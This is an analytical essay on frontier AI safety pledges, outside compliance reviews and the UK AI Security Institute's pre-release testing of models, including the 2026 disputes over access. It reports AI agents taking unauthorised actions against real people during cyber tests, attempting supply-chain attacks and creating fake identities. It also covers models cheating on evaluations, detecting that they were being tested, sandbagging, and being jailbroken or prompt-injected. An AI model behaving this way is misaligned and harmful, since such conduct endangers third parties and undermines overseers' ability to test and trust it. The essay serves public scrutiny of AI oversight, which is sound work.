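Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording. Commitment IV, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, makes no exception for a company in a close race, so a developer that would go ahead because a competitor might overtake it has added its own exception. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, which Anthropic did. But that permission is for changing how a company keeps the commitments, and it would be odd if it allowed a company to drop one of them.

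Anthropic can reasonably argue that rewriting its policy did not break its promise, because it would do that only by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds. A footnote in the Seoul text is also loose enough to let Anthropic define those thresholds by the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. Anthropic has therefore given up the policy that would have made it keep the promise, but has not necessarily broken the promise yet.

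By May 2025, Meta and OpenAI had already moved in this direction, defining acceptable risk partly by reference to what their competitors had released, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). If every company does this, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's study too, but that study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy,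 which still contained the pledge to pause.

### What the UK government did

Ministers had a chance to take a position on Google before the open letter. In early summer 2025 an MP asked whether the government would talk to Google about compliance, and then asked for the government's assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro against the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, the junior technology minister, answered the first question on 2 July (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI had ongoing discussions with the major developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed Google's latest framework.

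Five days later she gave the same answer to the MP's request for an assessment of Google's conduct, according to Parallel Parliament. She praised a document but did not say whether the company had kept its promises.

The government does not appear to have made any public statement about Anthropic's dropped pledge. Sir Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, asked in the Commons on 20 May 2026 how ministers were engaging with the company. His question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), was about the ability of new models to find weaknesses in software and did not mention the policy change.

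The government has not publicly assigned anyone to monitor compliance. When an MP asked in July 2025 how ministers would ensure that signatories honoured their commitments, Clark again referred to AISI's discussions, as Parallel Parliament records. She did not name an official responsible for checking, give a timetable or mention a public report. AISI analysed what the frameworks have in common but did not score them.

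AISI is also poorly placed to accuse a company in public, since a developer criticised for breaking a promise might be slower to hand over its next model. Private discussions may well have improved some frameworks, but the public can't tell. Charities, researchers and journalists, who can see only what companies publish, have been left to track and score compliance and to complain about breaches.

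### Paying an outsider to check

In a 2025 paper, Homewood, Williams and their co-authors propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body examines whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had both already committed to commissioning one when the paper came out. The idea comes from industries such as finance and aviation, where outside reviews are routine.

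The main attraction of a review is access to material that stays inside the company, such as internal reports, interviews with staff and the systems that monitor a model. Employees tend to follow rules more closely when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers. A credible review could also help with the collective action problem Anthropic faces, since a company is more likely to be patient when it has evidence that its competitors are following their own safety rules.

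Homewood and colleagues compare several types of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to conduct compliance reviews and handle secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but have no experience of compliance reviews. The paper suggests combining the two, though at least one of its authors is affiliated with METR, which would be a candidate for the work.

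Reviews also have costs. The paper doesn't estimate them, but it lists the reviewers' fees and the time of managers, lawyers and technical staff. Some of these costs are the same for companies of any size, so they would be harder for a small developer to bear. A reviewer may also learn valuable secrets that could then be stolen. The paper cites 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and describes how an insider at Amazon Web Services exploited a weakness found during a compliance review to reach Capital One's banking data.

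A review could also reach the wrong result. A reviewer that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be generous, and staff may keep quiet if they fear retaliation. Vague frameworks make this more likely, because a reviewer cannot easily say that a company broke a promise to consider something where appropriate. The low scores in SaferAI's study suggest that reviewers would often face this difficulty.

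How much a review achieves depends on how ambitious it is. In the paper's minimalist version, an accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company only has to announce that a review took place. This would be cheap, but the public would learn almost nothing. In the comprehensive version, the reviewers also see technical systems and return every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and delays some work until it complies in key areas.

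Even a thorough review of this kind checks only whether a company followed its own policy. It could have caught xAI's failure to share evaluation results for Grok 4, because xAI had promised in its framework to share them. It would not have counted Anthropic's dropped pledge as a breach, since a company that rewrites its policy can comply fully with the new version. Judging whether the policy itself is good enough requires a separate assessment, which the paper calls an adequacy review.

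### From promise to law

The strongest argument for the Seoul commitments is that they spread a practice legislators could then require. At least three companies had safety frameworks before the summit, and twelve had them ten months later. Companies had to write down which dangers they tested for and what they would do about them. SaferAI could then compare the frameworks, and officials deciding what to demand could see the gaps it found.

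Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such frameworks, had argued that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation, and this is roughly what happened. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Legislators found it easier to require a document that leading companies had already shown they could write. In California, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

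The Chinese signatories didn't publish frameworks of their own, but in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a model framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk.

It is harder to say how much of this resulted from the Seoul summit. Anthropic's policy predates the summit by eight months, and developers selling in Europe would have faced pressure to write frameworks anyway once the EU began preparing its code. Still, the summit gave companies a common deadline, and several had no published framework before it. The British government deserves some credit for that, although other governments turned the promise into a legal duty.

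## How the AI Security Institute tests a model before release

AISI tests the models themselves, whereas SaferAI and the other critics of the frameworks worked from documents. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the model broke into the hardest simulated network AISI had built, with no human help.

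### The agreement with the developer

The AI Security Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In November 2024 it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models.

The companies describe their agreements with AISI in general terms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the work began as consultations and became an ongoing partnership, with access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. OpenAI lists joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, security testing of whole products, and quick feedback so that it can fix what the testers find. Google DeepMind expanded an existing partnership in December 2025 with a memorandum of understanding on research. Microsoft reached an agreement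 in May 2026 covering high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

The public knows what the agreements are for and roughly what AISI can see. A dispute would be about other terms, such as how many days before a launch AISI receives a model, whether it may test every new version, and whether a company can ask it to keep a result private. The companies' accounts don't make clear how, or whether, the agreements cover these points. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 despite its ongoing partnership.

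### Safeguards on or off

AISI often tests a different version of a model from the one customers get. A developer's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. For cyber tests, AISI has these classifiers switched off. OpenAI says this is to measure "underlying capability". If a model refuses to attack a network, AISI can't tell whether it could have done so, and this matters because a criminal may find a way round the refusal or steal the weights.

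AISI needs a model's safeguards switched on to test them, and it helps to see how they work. In 2025 OpenAI gave its testers non-public safeguard prototypes, versions of models with certain guardrails removed, and a view of its internal safety monitoring, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*. Ordinary customers and researchers using the public product would not have this access.

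Testing a capable model without its safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, and deliberately gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

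AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing test design. It ran Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, without internet access.

### What AISI tests

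AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of the procedure. It lists four areas: misuse (in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology), effects on society, autonomous systems, and safeguards. The institute narrowed its work on society when it changed its name in 2025, but it has since done more on loss of control.

The quickest method is to ask the model a large set of questions, such as how to solve a problem in a laboratory procedure. Another AI model marks the answers against a scheme written by specialists, and AISI compares the marking model's scores with those of human experts. These tests cover many topics with little effort, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because using a model in practice is different from setting it exam questions.

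For cyber and autonomy, testers turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and a task to complete over many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the agent must find data hidden in a computer system. Red-teaming by specialists takes more staff time. The slowest method, a human uplift study, compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search.

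An uplift study comes closest to measuring what governments care about, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. It is also the hardest test to run before a launch, because it needs volunteers, careful design and time. Because AISI can't ask people to make a pathogen, its biology studies use harmless tasks that need similar skills. AISI then has to show that success at those tasks indicates danger.

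To test for loss of control, AISI observes what a model does when nobody has told it to cause harm. It has examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those of its users. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

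A model may realise it is being tested, so good behaviour in any of these tests is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, and despite the precautions the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. It has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

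### How long it takes

AISI's 2024 account divides testing into three tiers. If a faster tier produces a worrying or surprising result, AISI moves to a more thorough one.

| Tier | What it involves | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out the model's abilities, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
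| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks |

AISI called this an ideal it was working towards. Testing a model through all three tiers would take well over a month, a long time for a company with a launch date. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy for four days.

Four days were enough because the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and a few more would have changed little. Failure over the same four days would have been much weaker evidence, because a successful attack can be slow. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the test, took a median of 42.6 hours per successful run. AISI can run many copies at once, but this does not shorten each run, and only two runs of that length fit one after the other into four days.

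### The findings and who publishes them

Ministers, like the developer, may learn of AISI's findings before the public does. The Prime Minister had the Zero Energy results before a speech calling for limits to keep AI under human control, according to TuttoTech's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera in poche ore la rete di prova più protetta* (2026). He gave the speech on 30 November, the day before AISI published the results.

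AISI publishes results on its website. In May 2024 it identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki. Readers could see how capable leading models were but could not hold any company to account. AISI now names the models in its main posts.

Developers publish some outside findings in system cards and choose how prominent to make them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described independent tests in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI left those findings out of its launch announcement.

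### Joint testing with the United States

AISI and its American counterpart agreed on 1 April 2024 to test models jointly and share research, staff and model access. That August the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tech Monitor, it planned to work with AISI on feedback to both companies.

The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. A month later they published one of OpenAI's o1. The tests showed that two governments could examine a company's unreleased model together, which was also simpler for the companies than dealing with two separate sets of testers.

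In July 2026 the institutes assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. AISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test such a model after its release, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

The partnership has given AISI earlier and better access than Britain could probably have got alone. It has also tied that access to American policy, as the White House's request to developers in September 2026 showed.

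### Attacks on simulated companies

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

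The following month AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also beat "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's figures for those runs.

| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
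| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI was cautious about the April result because the network had no staff defending it and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, though it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. But AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The model was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who could afford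 more tokens might have done better.

AISI built Zero Energy to test models against better defences. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, helped to review the defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed networks with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker, and AISI told the models only what they had to obtain.

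Across 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, which is far cheaper than hiring a skilled attacker and down from GPT-6 Astra's median of $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports' comparison of that time with the five months spent building the network is misleading, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs and the fastest run is not typical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded.

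The models also surprised AISI by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI gave many reasons for caution. The safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations now rely on. AISI had also set up a router wrongly, so the models could reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The next version of the simulation will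 correct this and test attacks from outside and inside the network separately, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The router error is the most serious of these, because getting in is often a large part of an attack. The models showed that they could take over a well-protected network from a foothold inside it, but not that they could gain that foothold.

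Other limits mean the test may have understated what the models can do. AISI did not give them a human partner, and better tools or a larger budget could have improved their results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own. He also stressed that the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

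### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report brought together two years of tests to show how fast the technology is moving. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the findings. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it had risen from under 5% to more than 40% in two years. Models also outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

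The report also covered AISI's tests of safeguards, in which testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Several hours of expert work would discourage a casual criminal, but probably not a foreign intelligence service. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

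These figures soon went out of date. In the report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI said it could not yet tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a new trend. Because the estimates change so fast, the posts on individual models are a better guide than an annual report.

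### What the tests have changed

The most detailed evidence that AISI's work changes products comes from 2025. Between May and August, its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse. According to LLMBase's summary of OpenAI's account, the company responded by making engineering fixes, enforcing its policies more strictly and giving its classifiers extra training.

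AISI and CAISI found ways to break Anthropic's safeguards, and vulnerabilities to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. Anthropic also improved its defences as a result, according to Plushcap's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits these joint evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies.

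Everyone who reported these fixes had an interest in showing that the partnership worked. But OpenAI's account gives a period, a rough number of reports and the kinds of fixes that followed, so it is much more informative than a general claim of influence. When the Trends Report came out, Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of working with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used". He was probably right about some models. The 40-fold improvement in safeguards is harder to credit to AISI, because companies have their own testers and reasons to prevent misuse.

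These are all repairs to safeguards and products. No developer in these cases delayed or cancelled a model's launch, or restricted who could use it, because of AISI's findings. A developer may have done so privately, but the public evidence supports only the claim that AISI makes released models harder to misuse.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the Zero Energy runs. The public version has the safeguards that AISI had switched off, so the quick release doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored AISI. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "critical" for cyber security, the top level in its own framework, and AISI's result supported that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

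It had more effect outside the company. On the day AISI published, the NCSC advised organisations to assume that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours. Haigh expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. Warning people early is close to the institute's original mission of minimising surprise, and it is useful even if a developer changes nothing.

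### Objections and AISI's answers

AISI admits that it is hard to test rigorously on tight timelines, particularly before a release. Only the developer can extend the time available, but AISI can make better use of it through its tiers and a tool that keeps a test running while the result is uncertain and stops it once more runs would add little.

A test can also miss a danger completely. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators therefore need advantages that attackers lack, and AISI has some, including model versions without safeguards and expert knowledge of weapons. But AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was still a long way from measuring the most a determined attacker could get out of a model.

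AISI won't certify a model as safe because it cannot show that no serious danger remains. This uncertainty is also its best argument against a power to approve releases, but it is a weaker argument against a power to delay them. To justify a delay, AISI would only have to show that a particular danger exists, such as a model's ability to break into a hardened network or a safeguard that fails within minutes.

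Others object to AISI's dependence on goodwill. AISI presents itself as a constructive partner, and companies have shown it prototypes and monitoring systems that they might have fought to keep from an inspector. But AISI can lose this voluntary access at short notice, as it did in September 2026.

Critics also object that AISI and the developers choose which findings to publish and when. AISI can fairly withhold some details that would help criminals, but the public should at least know which models it tested before release, for how long, and in which areas, since a short list of these facts would reveal no method of attack.

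Giving outside evaluators access to a model also creates security risks for its developer. A May 2026 report by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert of RUSI, a British defence think tank, examined how that access could leak a company's secrets or let state-backed hackers reach the model. Google supported the project and, like other developers, has an interest in the subject, but the concern is hard to dismiss after AISI's own incident in July. A company could reasonably ask how AISI protects an unreleased model before handing it over.

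The hardest gap to close is in testing models that a company uses internally before anyone outside has seen them. Pre-deployment testing is timed to the launch, but by then a developer's staff and agents may have been using the model for weeks. In 2024 AISI proposed also testing during training, whenever a model overtakes the best existing one, and Anthropic has given it access at several stages of development. In 2026 AISI also began testing the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, and in October it set out the technical practices it wants from developers. It still relies on developers to tell it that a new model exists.

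## When access was withheld in 2026

AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026. Later that month, according to officials in both countries, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. By mid-October AISI was testing new models again. Much of the public account of these weeks comes from unnamed officials, and the companies have said very little.

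### The American controls of June

The US government had already cut off foreign users once that year, in June, when it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after finding a jailbreak. The controls covered all foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks. The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

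On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 could be released more widely, but Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI nevertheless ran Mythos 5 in its cyber tests in July, so it must have had a separate arrangement for access.

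In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners". In August, according to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

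### The refusal of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use powerful models to find and fix software flaws. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

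The exclusion of foreigners was therefore public from the first day. On 9 September the Financial Times reported that it covered AISI, while comparable American organisations had received the model. An unnamed British government source told the paper that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but nobody has confirmed this and Anthropic declined to comment.

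AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, about access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The letter shows that AISI did not have the model and that Anthropic had not singled it out, but it does not show whether the company or the American government made the decision.

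Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that Anthropic kept from AISI before launch, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times called it the first time any developer had done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That is too broad, because Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in 2025.

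The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions the same day. Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson was more direct, saying that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release "only last week".

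That is good evidence that Britain had not lost access to frontier models generally, but testing GPT-6 Astra could not show AISI what Mythos 5.1 could do. In April AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the cyber risks, as Farrell (2026) describes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. AISI could give no such warning about Mythos 5.1. The immediate risk to Britain was smaller because only approved American organisations could use the model, though anyone who stole the weights could have used it anywhere.

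### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham was in New York that day to meet Donald Trump, and during the trip he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

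Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official, according to CNA. On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard. Unnamed sources in both governments provide good evidence that the request was made, but its terms are unclear because nobody has published it. For example, it may have had a time limit or covered only some versions of a model.

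The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern about a model that can find flaws in widely used software, and AISI's own tests in July had led to actions against real people. But British hospitals and banks need time to fix their systems too, and AISI cannot help them prepare for a model it has not seen.

The senior official told Politico that American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard called the request a change of policy. Both could be accurate if American agencies had been reviewing models first for some time but had not previously asked companies to make AISI wait. Any American review of GPT-6 Astra left AISI time to test the model before its release.

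A rule that Americans go first may delay AISI only slightly or use up all the time before a launch, depending on how fast the American review is. AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If that body does the reviewing, delays are a real possibility.

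It is also unclear whether the companies complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that AISI "won't be granted access", a stronger claim than that the companies had been asked to withhold it. Stan wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, but gave the example of Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The three models of 22 September had already launched when Politico published its story, so AISI could presumably use the versions that customers had. If the companies did withhold access, AISI would have lost the chance to test the models before launch and to study them without their safeguards.

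The British government did not deny the report. It said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The United States also has a more formal way to decide who sees a model early. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and allows "trusted partners" to receive early access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. AISI would be an obvious choice of trusted partner, but neither government appears to have said publicly that it is one. Even if it were, it would hold that status at the discretion of the United States.

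### How access returned

Narayan, the AI minister, announced the return of access on 12 October, the day he gave his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) at Imperial College London. The Indian Express reported him as saying that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Argon is a Google model, so naming it did not show that AISI had received anything those two companies had held back. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that, after conversations with the Americans, he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so they did not need to explain what had been restored.

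Firmer evidence came in November, when AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people in July, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. AISI and Anthropic were clearly still cooperating, but on the older model.

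| Model | Date in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | By June | Yes | Minister in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | No | Letter from AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released early September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Launched 22 September | Not known | Unnamed officials, who describe only a request |
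| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October | Not stated | AI minister |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released mid-November | Yes | AISI's published results |

In September neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether British researchers would receive Mythos 5.1 later, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted. No public statement appears to have answered the question by early December. The terms on which access returned are also secret, as is whether American agencies still see each model first. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether they do, since AISI could have received the model after an American review.

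On 28 November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The delay could give AISI more time with the model if Anthropic chooses to share it.

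### The complaints of 2024

AISI had struggled to get access to models long before the White House took an interest. Three of the four developers in the Bletchley agreement had still not provided the promised access in late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The following month, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and considered that such a refusal would contravene the Bletchley agreement.

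AISI was still new in early 2024, and developers had reason to wonder whether it could test their models well or keep them secure. The problem had eased by November, when AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint test.

By September 2026 that explanation no longer held. AISI had a long record of testing, including for Anthropic, yet Anthropic still left it out. AISI's good reputation had helped it gain access but could not guarantee it.

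### The argument from dependence

The events of 2026 suggest that British testing of unreleased models can stop without anyone in Britain deciding that it should. AISI can test such a model only if its developer agrees, and a foreign government can influence that decision.

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. In November 2026, another Commons committee listed this as one of ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

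The best evidence for the second premise is the June export controls, a formal act of the US government that caused Anthropic to suspend access. The September request also supports the premise, though its effect on the companies is uncertain. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 shows that the company was also coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have the model.

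The conclusion follows from these premises even if the White House had nothing to do with the refusal of Mythos 5.1, because it is about what can happen. It doesn't show that interruptions will be frequent or long. Narayan announced the return of access 18 days after Politico's report, and Britain had passed no law in the meantime. The United States also has reasons to want AISI involved, because AISI has far more money than the American testing body and shares its findings.

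The government's point about GPT-6 Astra likewise shows only that one leading developer was willing to give AISI a model that week. OpenAI could have refused as freely as Anthropic did, and ministers would have had no more power to object.

### Would a British law have changed the result?

Narayan began his October speech with the first factory inspectors, whom Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without inspectors to enforce them. AISI has the opposite problem, because it has expert inspectors but no law to back them. In April, Farrell praised the speed of the British response to Mythos Preview but argued that it lacked enforcement power. He wanted Europe to combine British expertise with the EU's legal powers.

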